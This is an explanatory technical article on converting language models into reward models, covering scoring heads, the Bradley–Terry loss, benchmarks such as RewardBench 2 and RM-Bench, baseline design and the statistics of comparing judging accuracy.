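# Turning Language Models into Reward Models and Measuring the Effect on Judging

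## What it means to turn a language model into a reward model

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a measure of how good the answer is. Developers use these measures to train other models and to choose among their answers, mostly for tasks where no program can check the result and the standard is what people prefer. They almost always build a reward model by converting an existing language model, which has already learned a great deal about language and the world from its training text. The conversion can range from adding a written instruction to retraining every weight. Developers have to test whether the converted model ranks answers better than the original did, and the outcome depends on which model they started from, what they changed and what they compared the converted model with.

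### From next-token probabilities to a score

A language model outputs probabilities for tokens, the words and word fragments that make up its vocabulary. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) write the probability of a whole text as the product of each token's probability given all the tokens before it. To produce each of these probabilities, the network computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers. A final layer (the unembedding layer, or language-modeling head) then turns the hidden state into one number per token of the vocabulary. In the version of GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues used, the hidden state had 1,280 entries and the vocabulary had 50,257 tokens. None of those 50,257 outputs measures the quality of a text, and a text that is fluent but false can have a high probability.

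A reward model has to return a single number for the whole answer, or at least a decision between two answers. The common way to get a number is to remove the unembedding layer and put a scoring head in its place, a small layer that computes

r(x, y) = w · h + b

where x is the prompt, y the answer, h the hidden state at the last token, and w and b the new weights. For a hidden state of 1,280 entries that makes 1,281 new parameters. The last token is the natural place to read the score, because in a model that works from left to right only the last position can draw on the complete answer. The standard recipe discards the outputs at all the other tokens, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out.

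The alternative keeps the unembedding layer and uses the model's ability to write. The model acts as a judge. It receives the prompt with one or more answers and writes a verdict, from which a program extracts the choice or grade. The program can instead use the probability of a verdict word such as "Yes" as a graded score. A judge trained for this task is a generative reward model. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls models with a scoring head discriminative and separates pointwise models, which score each answer on its own, from pairwise models, which only pick the better of two.

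A scoring head needs only one forward pass through the network, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) treats as its defining feature. A judge that explains itself needs a pass for every token it writes, but people can read the explanation. Researchers disagree about which form judges better. Lambert (2025) writes in the regularly updated textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that generative reward models tend to trail the others on reward-model evaluations. Liu and colleagues conclude that on some reasoning tasks, generative models usually do better than discriminative models with the same starting point.

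### What the scores are for

The most prominent use is training. A policy, meaning the language model under training, writes answers; the reward model scores them; and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The algorithm in the early work was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. Developers usually also subtract a penalty from the score:

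R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the model it started as, and β is the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows as the policy moves away from π₀, which keeps its output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score, without changing any weights. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a third use, filtering data, in which developers sample many answers, rank them with the reward model and keep the good ones to train a later model.

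These uses require different things of the scores. Best-of-N requires only that the best answer to a given prompt score highest. Reinforcement learning also depends on how large the differences between scores are. A filter with one fixed cutoff for a whole dataset compares answers to unrelated prompts, which the model isn't trained to do, as the training loss below shows.

### The starting model

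The starting model is the checkpoint that developers convert into a reward model, and it may have been through up to four stages of training. Pretraining teaches a network to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning continues the same kind of training on example answers to instructions. Preference training moves the model toward answers that people or other models have marked as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this by taking gradient steps directly on the marked pairs, with no separate reward model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training strengthens those that earn a high reward from a reward model or from a program that checks the result.

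A model trained with DPO can serve as both a policy and a reward model. It can score answers without a new head, using an implicit reward equal to a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability after training to its probability before.

The term "base model" is used inconsistently in this literature. Lambert uses it for a model that has only been pretrained. The "Base Model" column in *RewardBench 2* lists checkpoints from after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) uses the term both ways. The base models in its title are 40 chat models, but in its comparison of training stages the base model is the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B. The distinction matters because this pretrained model scored 72.9 on a judging benchmark when Ahrabian and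 colleagues added a scoring head to it, while five models trained further from it and converted in the same way scored between 80.2 and 84.2.

The model's training stage also affects how to interpret a gain in judging. An instruction-tuned model has had at least supervised fine-tuning, and often preference training too, so it may have had some of its judging skill before the conversion. To attribute an improvement to the conversion, an experimenter needs an unconverted baseline, the same checkpoint judging by other means such as prompting.

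### Where a conversion can act

The simplest conversion changes only the prompt. Lambert reproduces a well-known example from the chat evaluation MT-Bench, in which the model must compare two answers to a user's question, write a short explanation, ignore the answers' order and length, and finish with a fixed code for the first answer, the second or a tie. Because the weights stay the same, prompting is both a conversion in its own right and the usual baseline for more extensive ones.

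A second option is to train new output weights and freeze everything beneath them. The reward model in *OR Else* (2026) is a frozen Llama-3.2-1B with a two-layer network on top, which reduces the 2,048 entries of the last hidden state to 512 and then to one. Only this head, with about a million parameters, was trained on the 8,000 preference pairs (prompts with two answers, one marked as better). A head on a frozen model can use only what that model already computes at the last token, so if the head judges well, the relevant information was there before training.

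Training all the weights removes that limit because the network can form new features useful for scoring. *CRISP* (2026), a project on reward models for cultural propriety, put a randomly initialized linear head on Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B and trained head and network together for two epochs. Training this way can also erase old features or lead the network to memorize a small dataset, and it takes far more memory because the optimizer keeps running averages for every weight it updates.

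Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is an option between the two. It freezes each large weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so the layer uses W₀ + BA. For a matrix with n_out rows and n_in columns and a correction of rank k, the adapter has k(n_in + n_out) parameters instead of n_in × n_out. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) mentions dimensions such as 4,096 and uses a rank of 8. For a square matrix of that size, the adapter has 65,536 parameters, 256 times fewer than the full matrix's 16.8 million. The original paper, *LoRA* (2021), reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and quality on par with or better than full fine-tuning on the models it compared. That comparison was not specific to reward models. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model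 Agents* (2026) trains a LoRA adapter together with a new scoring layer, which is trained in full because it is small and starts from random values.

Last, a conversion can change the network's activations, the hidden states it computes as it runs, without changing its weights. For example, adding a fixed vector to the hidden state at one layer changes what the later layers compute, including the final verdict or score.

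### Three meanings of patching

A patch is a targeted change to a finished model, made without retraining it. The word covers three operations that otherwise have little in common.

Weight merging combines two models that have the same architecture and are usually derived from the same earlier model. In the simplest form, each weight of the new model is a weighted average of the corresponding weights in the two originals, (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂. Merging a reward model with a model specialized in mathematics, for example, is meant to make it better at judging mathematical answers without new preference pairs.

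Editing a scoring head changes only the vector w. Suppose a unit vector u in the hidden state space tracks the length of an answer, and w has a nonzero component along u. Replacing w with w − (w · u)u removes that direction's contribution from every score and leaves the rest of the head unchanged. The network still represents length, but the component along u no longer affects the reward.

Activation patching, the usual name for swapping activations, is an experiment on how a model works. A researcher runs a reward model on a good answer and stores a hidden state from some layer, then runs the model on a bad answer with the stored state in place of the original. If the bad answer's score rises toward the good answer's, that location carries information the score depends on. The experiment doesn't change the reward model itself. So a report that "patching" altered a model's judgments may describe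 either a lasting repair or a temporary intervention, which require different evidence.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

Most scoring heads learn from preference pairs through a loss that takes its name from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published a method for ranking items from paired comparisons in 1952. Their model gives each item a positive strength p, and the probability that item 1 beats item 2 is

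P(1 beats 2) = p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)

A scoring head can output negative numbers, so reward modelers write each strength as p = eʳ, with r the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e to the power r₁ gives

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training then looks for the weights under which the recorded preferences are most probable. Maximizing the logarithm of that probability is the same as minimizing its negative, and so the loss for one pair, averaged over the dataset, is

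L = −log σ(r_better − r_worse)

If the marked answer in a pair scores 2.0 and the other scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5, the preference probability is σ(1.5) = 0.82, and the loss is −log 0.82 = 0.20. The table shows this case and some others. Its last column gives 1 minus the preference probability, the factor that determines how strongly the pair affects the weights.

| Score of marked answer | Score of other answer | Difference | Preference probability | Loss | Strength of push |
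|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 102.0 | 100.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.18 | 1.70 | 0.82 |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes the push as largest for pairs with similar scores. This differs somewhat from the formula, in which the push is larger for a pair in the wrong order than for a tie, and fades only once the order is right and the gap between the scores is wide.

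The first two rows show the most important property for anyone who uses the scores: adding 100 to both changes nothing, because (r₁ + c) − (r₂ + c) = r₁ − r₂ for any constant c. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, since the two answers in a pair always share a prompt. The loss therefore depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt and does not set the zero point of the scale. If an answer to one question scores 3 and an answer to another scores 1, that does not establish that the first answer is better. This does not affect best-of-N, which only compares answers to one prompt, but it does affect a fixed cutoff applied across prompts.

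Doubling the scores in the first row, by contrast, widens the gap to 3.0 and raises the probability to 0.95, so the loss does determine the size of the gaps. A gap is the logarithm of the odds that a labeler prefers the marked answer, so a gap of 1.5 corresponds to odds of about 4.5 to 1. These odds don't measure how much better the answer is. Some datasets do record degrees of preference. Meta's Llama 2 team added a margin to the loss to use them, but according to Lambert, the company dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

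### Where the method came from

Ziegler and colleagues, at OpenAI, wanted to train GPT-2 on tasks defined only by human judgment, such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone or summarizing a post. They asked people to compare texts because, in early trials, people had trouble giving consistent absolute grades. To build the reward model, they added a randomly initialized linear function to GPT-2's final hidden state and then trained it. They started from a language model because they thought a reward model "needs to understand language". Unlike in later practice, they started from the pretrained model directly for summarization and did supervised fine-tuning first only for the style tasks. Another difference is that labelers chose the best of four texts, so the loss spread probability over four scores instead of the two used in Bradley–Terry.

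The now-standard form appeared a year later in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) took a model they had already fine-tuned to write summaries, added a randomly initialized linear head and trained it on pairs of summaries. The loss doesn't fix a zero point, so they shifted the scores after training to make human-written reference summaries average zero. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with these rewards over the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

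In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the recipe to general instructions to produce InstructGPT. They removed the unembedding layer from a fine-tuned GPT-3 and trained the model to output a scalar. Labelers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. The team processed all the pairs from each prompt together because shuffling them into the dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass. They chose a 6-billion-parameter reward model after finding that training one with 175 billion parameters could be unstable.

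The recipe has changed little since, but the starting models are now larger and have had more prior training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) added a linear layer to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and trained it with the same loss for one epoch. How much better reward models can judge depends partly on the people who supply the preferences. The InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of the labelers who supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time. The training labelers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons.

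## How judging quality is scored with and without the conversion

Developers mostly tested early reward models on held-out parts of preference datasets, such as the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* that accuracy on such sets tops out at 60 to 70%, because labelers disagree about so many of the pairs. They built a public benchmark, RewardBench, from pairs in which one answer is better for a reason people can check, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the other answer. Reward models can be compared with one another on a shared benchmark, but comparing a reward model with the language model it came from takes more work, because the original doesn't output a score.

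### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen answer and a rejected one. The reward model scores the two separately and gets the pair right if the chosen answer scores higher, so guessing would get about 50% right. The pairs fall into four categories. Chat (358 pairs) pairs answers from stronger models with answers from weaker ones. Chat Hard (456) includes answers designed to fool language-model judges, such as a good response to a slightly different question. Safety (740) tests whether the model prefers refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones that contain an alarming word. Reasoning (1,431) pairs correct code with buggy code in six programming languages, and human-written math solutions with incorrect ones from a language model. A reward model could get some of those math pairs right by recognizing the human style, without checking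 the math.

The Reasoning score weights code and math equally, although there are 984 code pairs and 447 math pairs. The original leaderboard also had a fifth section of older preference test sets, which counted half as much as each of the others. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, the top model in the 2024 paper, scored 89.0 with that section and would have scored 90.8 without it.

For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues assembled 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. In five of the six domains, the model must pick the one right answer from four, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%.

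| Domain | Prompts | Right answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Accurate | Contain errors, some of them planted |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Meets an added constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | Miss the constraint |
| Math | 183 | Correct result | Incorrect results |
| Safety | 450 | Declines a request it should not fulfill | Comply |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question | Answer an altered version of it |
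| Ties | 102 | Several equally valid answers | Several invalid answers |

The final score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so a prompt in Precise instruction following counts about three times as much as one in Focus.

Ties, which covers questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", has its own scoring rule. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without scoring red far above green. The Ties score is a weighted combination of two checks: whether all the right answers outscore all the wrong ones, and whether the margin between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. Suppose the right answers score between 3.0 and 3.8 and the best wrong answer scores 2.6. The model passes only the ordering check, because the margin of 0.4 is smaller than the spread of 0.8. If the best wrong answer scored 2.0, the margin would be 1.0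 and the model would pass both.

### What RM-Bench and Preference Proxy Evaluations add

RM-Bench separates content from style. Each prompt comes with a right and a wrong answer, both written in three styles of increasing length and formatting, giving nine pairs. In the easy pairs the right answer has the more elaborate style, in the normal pairs the styles match, and in the hard pairs the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists a 27-billion-parameter reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, at 88.9% on the easy pairs and 42.1% on the hard ones, below the 50% expected from guessing. Its average of 67.6% doesn't show this weakness. An intervention against the style bias in a smaller Gemma reward model raised hard accuracy by 10.2 points but the average by only 1.7, because easy accuracy fell.

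Preference Proxy Evaluations has one part on human preference and one on correctness. The preference part has 16,038 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of anonymous models. It measures agreement with those users, whether or not the answer they preferred was correct. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes the correctness part as 2,555 prompts from tests with checkable answers, such as the competition problems in MATH, with 32 model answers to each prompt. Having that many answers lets researchers simulate best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues object that developers use the same tests to evaluate finished language models, so a reward model may score well partly because the material is familiar.

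### Top scores and signs of tuning

The top scores on the original RewardBench are close to the maximum. Wizwand's *reward modeling* page, which aggregates published results, lists a high of 97.8 from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M, a scoring-head model that also averages 96.0 on RM-Bench. On RewardBench 2, a closely related Skywork model led the leaderboard of Malik and colleagues with 84.1. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later reported 90.7 for an unmodified Qwen3-235B model using an elaborate set of written grading criteria, though the model compared answers in pairs. Wizwand also lists a score of 92.1 without naming the model.

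Malik and colleagues found that leading models on RewardBench score 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2. For example, Skywork's model card lists Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B at 89.0 on RewardBench and 64.8 on RewardBench 2. The drop alone is weak evidence of tuning, because picking one answer from four is harder than picking one from two. If a model orders 90% of pairs correctly and its errors are independent, it would rank the right answer above all three wrong ones about 73% of the time (0.9³).

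Scores on the two benchmarks correlate less strongly for outside models than for the models Malik and colleagues trained, which they read as a possible sign of "metric capture" on the older benchmark. The correlation was 0.97 across 17 of their own models, but three deliberately bad models, trained on preferences with flipped labels, inflate that figure. Without those three, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.90.

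Developers can do this sort of tuning without training on test items, simply by keeping the choices that raise the score. In one pair of runs, Malik and colleagues used the same starting model, learning rate and number of epochs but different training data. The model trained on a preference dataset curated by Skywork scored 87.1 on RewardBench and 65.8 on RewardBench 2. The model trained on that dataset plus a second one scored 85.9 and 68.0. The differences are small and may be partly due to chance, but a developer who looked only at RewardBench would have kept the model that did worse on RewardBench 2.

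### Building the unconverted baseline

The starting model has no scoring head, so the experimenter has to build the unconverted baseline. Each way of building it measures a somewhat different thing.

The most common way to score the starting model is to prompt it to name the best answer or rate each from 1 to 10. The difference between its accuracy and the reward model's reflects the combined effect of the preference data, the new weights and the form of the output, as well as any trouble the starting model has with the instructions. A pretrained model may continue the text instead of judging it, and it will then score poorly even if its hidden states separate good answers from bad ones well.

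Reading the probability of the verdict token removes part of this problem. The experimenter ends the prompt where the verdict should come and compares the probabilities of "A" and "B", so the model always gives a usable, graded result. With both orders of the answers, the score for answer 1 over answer 2 is

s = ½ [log P(A)/P(B) with answer 1 first + log P(B)/P(A) with answer 2 first]

If the model's real preference is d and it has a constant bias c toward the letter A, the two terms are d + c and d − c, and the bias cancels when they are added. This baseline can be compared with a scoring head without the disadvantage of coarse written verdicts. But the model has to answer immediately, so it can't work through the problem first.

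Few-shot prompting adds some judged examples to the prompt. A few examples may convey the output format and the graders' standard without any training, so few-shot prompting shows how much of the conversion's gain comes from learning these. Lail and Markham (2026) tested a limited version in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, giving GPT-5.4 a scored example before each rating. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose by one or two points. An example from an unrelated domain helped as much as a high-scoring one from the same domain, so the examples probably taught the model how to use the scale rather than what to value.

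A linear probe comes closest to the reward model. The experimenter freezes the starting model and trains only a scoring head, using the same preference pairs and loss. Since the data, loss and type of output match, the remaining difference between the probe and the reward model comes from changing the weights beneath the head. The probe also uses the preference labels, so it can't show what the labels contribute.

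| Baseline | What separates it from the fully trained reward model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted verdict | Preference data, weights and form of output | Mixes judging with instruction following |
| Verdict-token probability | Preference data, weights and head, but not coarse verdicts | No written reasoning before the verdict |
| Few-shot prompting | Training beyond what a few examples convey | Results depend on the choice of examples |
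| Linear probe | Changes to the weights beneath the head | Already uses the preference labels |

Suppose a starting model scores 65 with a prompted verdict, 68 from its verdict probabilities and 74 with a probe, and the fully trained reward model scores 80. An experimenter who ran only the prompted baseline would report a gain of 15 points. Three of those points come from using the verdict probabilities, another six come from the probe, and only the last six required changes inside the network.

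The baseline must also use the same starting model. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark of difficult pairs with objectively correct answers, includes a comparison that ranks models as judges by keeping one judging prompt fixed and swapping the model. *Skill-RM* (2026) instead keeps the model fixed and changes the prompting method. With the same answers, random seed and decoding settings, Qwen3.5-27B scored 81.1 on RewardBench 2 with the plain prompt and 85.0 when it could use a library of grading instructions and tools. That gain of 3.9 points would have looked like 20 if the baseline had been the GPT-4o judge in the same results table, which scored 64.9.

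Jia and colleagues make a rare comparison between training and prompting the same starting model, Qwen3-8B. Skywork had trained its version on 26 million preference pairs, while Jia and colleagues kept the weights unchanged and gave the model written criteria in the prompt.

| Benchmark | Trained by Skywork | Prompted with criteria | Trained minus prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 78.2 | 75.1 | +3.1 |
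| Preference Proxy Evaluations (Chinese part) | 76.4 | 73.5 | +2.9 |
| RM-Bench | 82.6 | 92.4 | −9.8 |
| JudgeBench | 73.4 | 89.5 | −16.1 |

Whether the conversion helped depends on the benchmark. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Jia and colleagues used about 2,000 labeled preferences to refine their criteria, and because a judge that sees both answers has more information than a scoring head that sees one at a time. Still, it shows that the conversion can look like a clear success against a plain prompt but not against a stronger judge that hasn't been converted.

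### Answer order, ties and missing verdicts

A scoring head gives an answer the same score regardless of its position in the list. Judges that read several answers together often favor a position, and researchers correct for this in different ways, which can produce different accuracies from the same verdicts. *MatrixReward* (2026) averages the outcomes of the two orders. Jia and colleagues accept a preference only if it is the same in both orders and otherwise record a tie. If a judge is right in both orders on 70% of pairs, wrong in both on 10%, and right in only one order on the remaining 20%, averaging gives it an accuracy of 80%. Requiring agreement gives it 70% if ties count as errors.

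Judges that rate answers separately avoid the order problem, but Malik and colleagues observed that language models tend to give several of the four answers the same rating. Their rule gives half a point when the right answer shares the top rating with one other, a third when it shares it with two and a quarter when all four are equal. They also ran each judge with a prompt that shows all four answers at once and reported whichever setting did better. Prompts in the benchmark's Ties section can have more than 20 answers, so its code always uses separate ratings there, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. A finer scale may not solve the problem, because *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that fine-grained ratings gave finer distinctions between rewards but did not consistently improve accuracy.

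A judge sometimes gives no usable verdict, because the model ignores the required format or a safety filter blocks the request. If a judge is right on 80% of the pairs it decides but gives no usable verdict on 10% of all pairs, its accuracy is 72% when missing verdicts count as errors, 77% when they count as half a point, and 80% when the experimenter drops them. *MatrixReward* retries up to three times and then assigns a neutral reward. Lail and Markham also retry, and they lost a few dozen prompts to a content filter that blocked different prompts in different conditions. They recomputed their main results on the 1,710 prompts that all the main conditions shared, and no accuracy changed by more than 0.2 points. The scoring rule could matter far more for a weak starting model that often fails to give a usable verdict.

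Two papers use modified versions of the benchmark, so their results can't be compared directly with leaderboard scores. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out Ties, sets aside 100 prompts per domain for developing its method, and averages three runs. *RM-OPD* (2026) keeps only Math and Safety and splits each four-way choice into three pairs, so random guessing scores 50% instead of 25%.

### Tuning the converted model

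The score with the conversion also depends on training choices. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from one starting model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, on one dataset at three learning rates. The RewardBench 2 averages ranged from 55.6 to 60.0 after one epoch and from 49.8 to 61.9 after three. A single run at a poorly chosen learning rate could therefore make a useful conversion look harmful. Two runs with the same listed settings differed by about a point, presumably because of random factors such as the order of the training data.

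Trying many settings and reporting the best one creates the opposite error. If random variation has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the best of nine equally good runs will score, on average, about 1.2 points above their mean. Saving checkpoints throughout training and picking the one with the highest benchmark score has the same effect. Experimenters can avoid this by choosing the learning rate, seed and checkpoint on a separate validation set, then running the benchmark once at the end.

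Comparing a reward model with a prompted baseline is fair only if the prompt is tuned about as carefully as the reward model. Jia and colleagues' score on RewardBench 2 fell by 5.3 points when they replaced their optimized criteria with the experts' first draft and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. That drop is as large as many reported gains from training.

### How far prompting alone can go

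Lail and Markham tested two ways a developer could improve a judge without training it. They used the official RewardBench 2 rating prompt, switched off the models' extended reasoning and left out the Ties subset. The first method added a sentence to the prompt about what matters in the domain, such as whether the steps and final answer of a math solution are correct. They fixed these sentences before collecting any data. The second method, ensembling, averaged eight independent ratings of each answer. The results for GPT-5.4 were as follows.

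| Judge | Accuracy | Gain in points | Tie rate | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official prompt, one rating | 71.7% | – | 20.4% | 1.0 |
| Added criterion | 74.7% | 3.0 | 17.4% | 1.1 |
| Mean of eight ratings | 81.5% | 9.8 | 4.5% | 5.0 |
| Both | 83.6% | 11.9 | 3.2% | 5.3 |

The study's best result, 85.8%, came from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with both changes. The added criteria helped GPT-5.4 mainly in Math, where accuracy rose by 12 points. Using these criteria requires knowing each prompt's domain, and ordinary user requests don't come with that label as benchmark prompts do.

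Lail and Markham attribute most of the improvement to less noise rather than better judgment. Their scoring rule also makes the noise look more harmful, since it counts every tie as an error. If every tie were between two answers, one of them right, the partial-credit rule of Malik and colleagues would raise the baseline to about 82% and the eight-rating judge to about 84%, cutting the gain from ensembling to roughly 2 points. The actual gain under that rule is probably larger, because some ties don't include the right answer, but a good part of the 9.8 points may come from breaking ties.

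These accuracies pool all prompts, so they also differ from leaderboard averages. If the five domains were weighted equally, the GPT-5.4 baseline would score 65.8% and the combined version 78.6%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a small trained model, scores about 89% when its published domain scores are pooled over the same domains, which is higher than every prompted judge in the study. Measuring how much of its lead comes from training would require testing its own starting model with the same criteria and repeated ratings.

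That test could change the results considerably, because ensembling helps weak judges most. It added 9.8 points for GPT-5.4, 14.4 for the mini version and 19.1 for nano, the smallest. Researchers usually convert small open models. If they compare the result with a single sampled rating from the starting model, they may credit the training with an improvement that combining eight ratings would also have produced. Three ratings already capture about 70% of the gain, so the stronger baseline takes little compute. However, adding more instructions can lower scores. In *Skill-RM*, pasting all the grading resources directly into the prompt lowered the average over three benchmarks from 83.9 to 81.0.

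### How large a difference has to be

A benchmark is a sample of possible prompts, so its scores have sampling error. If a model's true accuracy in a domain is p and the domain has n prompts, the variance of the measured accuracy is p(1 − p)/n. RewardBench 2 averages six domains equally, which gives a standard error of

SE = (1/6) √[p(1 − p) × (1/475 + 1/160 + 1/183 + 1/450 + 1/495 + 1/102)]

If p = 0.75 and Ties is treated as plain accuracy, the standard error of the average is (1/6) √(0.1875 × 0.02787) = 0.012, or 1.2 points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±2.4 points. Ties has only 5% of the prompts but contributes 35% of the variance, because all domains have equal weight in the average.

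If two models were tested on separate samples of this size, the standard error of the difference would be 1.2 × √2 = 1.7 points, and only a gap of at least about 3.3 points would clearly exceed chance variation. But a reward model and its baseline answer the same prompts, many of which are easy or hard for both. A paired comparison uses only the prompts on which they differ. If b is the share of prompts that only the reward model gets right and c the share that only the baseline does, the gain is b − c and its variance per prompt is b + c − (b − c)².

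Suppose accuracy rises from 75% to 78% in every domain, with b = 0.08 and c = 0.05. The variance per prompt is 0.129 with pairing and 0.359 with separate samples. After averaging over the domains, the standard error of the 3-point gain is 1.0 points with pairing and 1.7 without. For the same data, the gain is therefore 3.0 standard errors with pairing, which is strong evidence, and 1.8 without, which is weak evidence.

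In Lail and Markham's results, the 95% intervals for the official prompt (71.7 ± 2.1) and the added criterion (74.7 ± 2.1) overlap. But when they resampled the prompts 2,000 times and compared both conditions on the same prompts, the added criterion scored higher in more than 99.9% of the samples. This paired analysis needs the result for each prompt, which most papers don't publish. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* page provides such results for 188 models and other test subjects on 1,824 RewardBench 2 items. Pairing doesn't account for variation between training runs, so a claim about a training method also needs several seeds.

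Gains reported as percentages are also easy to misread. The rise from 71.7% to 81.5% is a gain of 9.8 percentage points, a relative increase of 13.7%, and a 35% reduction in errors, from 28.3% of prompts to 18.5%.

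## Judging with few or no preference labels

Training on Skywork's 26 million preference pairs may have taught Qwen3-8B to judge answers, or it may mostly have brought out judgments the model could already make. Researchers call the first acquisition and the second elicitation. The two are easier to tell apart when converting a language model into a reward model takes few or no labels, because a handful of labels can't contain much information about what makes an answer good.

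### Predicting another model's grades

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, tested whether a pretrained model can predict how another model will grade its answers. They gave Qwen3-4B-Base a few examples of the format in its prompt. The model then answered a request and graded its own answer from 0 to 9 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-5.4 graded the same answer on the same attributes without seeing the model's grades. The measure of agreement, which Zhang and colleagues call calibration, is

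calibration = (1 − MAE/9)²

where MAE, the mean absolute error, is the average gap between the five pairs of grades. Perfect agreement gives 1 and the largest possible disagreement gives 0. Without any training, Qwen3-4B-Base reached 0.63 on the validation set of HelpSteer2, a dataset of graded answers, and between 0.50 and 0.70 on three sets of open-ended requests.

A calibration of 0.63 corresponds to a gap of about 1.8 points per grade. It isn't the share of predictions that were right, because poor predictions also earn partial credit. In one example, the untrained model wrongly described the AK-47 as a bullpup rifle, a design with the magazine behind the trigger. It gave itself 8 for both helpfulness and correctness, while the judge gave it 2 and 1. The average gap over all five attributes was 3.4 points, which still yields a calibration of 0.39.

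Zhang and colleagues describe the untrained scores as well above random guessing, but that is a weak baseline, and the published results don't include a constant guess for comparison. If the judge's grades were spread evenly from 0 to 9, random grades would score about 0.41, and a model that wrote 5 every time would score at least 0.52. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 0.52 on the Arena-Hard requests and 0.50 on the WildBench requests. Real grades bunch in the middle of the scale, so a well-chosen constant would probably score even higher than 0.52. The untrained model gave itself the same grades (8, 8, 8, 2 and 2) in both examples that the paper prints in full, although two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

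The training method, Self-Evaluation Elicitation, alternates two phases for 15 cycles on the same 160 prompts. In the reinforcement learning phase, the model writes eight answers per prompt and grades each one right after writing it. The reward is 0.7 times the answer's quality plus 0.3 times calibration. Quality is the judge's average grade for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, divided by 9. An answer without properly formatted grades receives a reward of −1.

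In the distillation phase, a program selects up to 400 of these answers, roughly balanced across low, middle and high grades where possible. It replaces the model's grades with the judge's and trains the model to predict them. The loss covers only the grade tokens, so this phase doesn't directly train the model to write different answers.

| Test set | Calibration before | Reinforcement learning only, about 5,000 prompts | Both phases, 160 prompts | Answer quality before and after both phases |
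|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 validation | 0.632 | 0.675 | 0.731 | 0.644 → 0.704 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.702 | 0.716 | 0.746 | 0.788 → 0.792 |
| Arena-Hard 2.0 | 0.517 | 0.547 | 0.609 | 0.568 → 0.575 |
| WildBench 2 | 0.504 | 0.541 | 0.609 | 0.560 → 0.567 |

The average error fell by 0.25 to 0.66 points. Distillation accounts for most of the improvement on Arena-Hard and WildBench, where a version without reinforcement learning updates reached 0.606 and 0.601. But that version wrote worse answers than the untrained model, with quality falling below 0.48 on both sets.

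The model received more supervision than the figure of 160 examples suggests, because GPT-5.4 graded up to 19,200 answers (eight per prompt in each of 15 cycles) on five attributes each. These labels came from another model, not from people, and covered only the trained model's own answers. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether the model could rank different answers to the same prompt, often written by other models, as a reward model has to.

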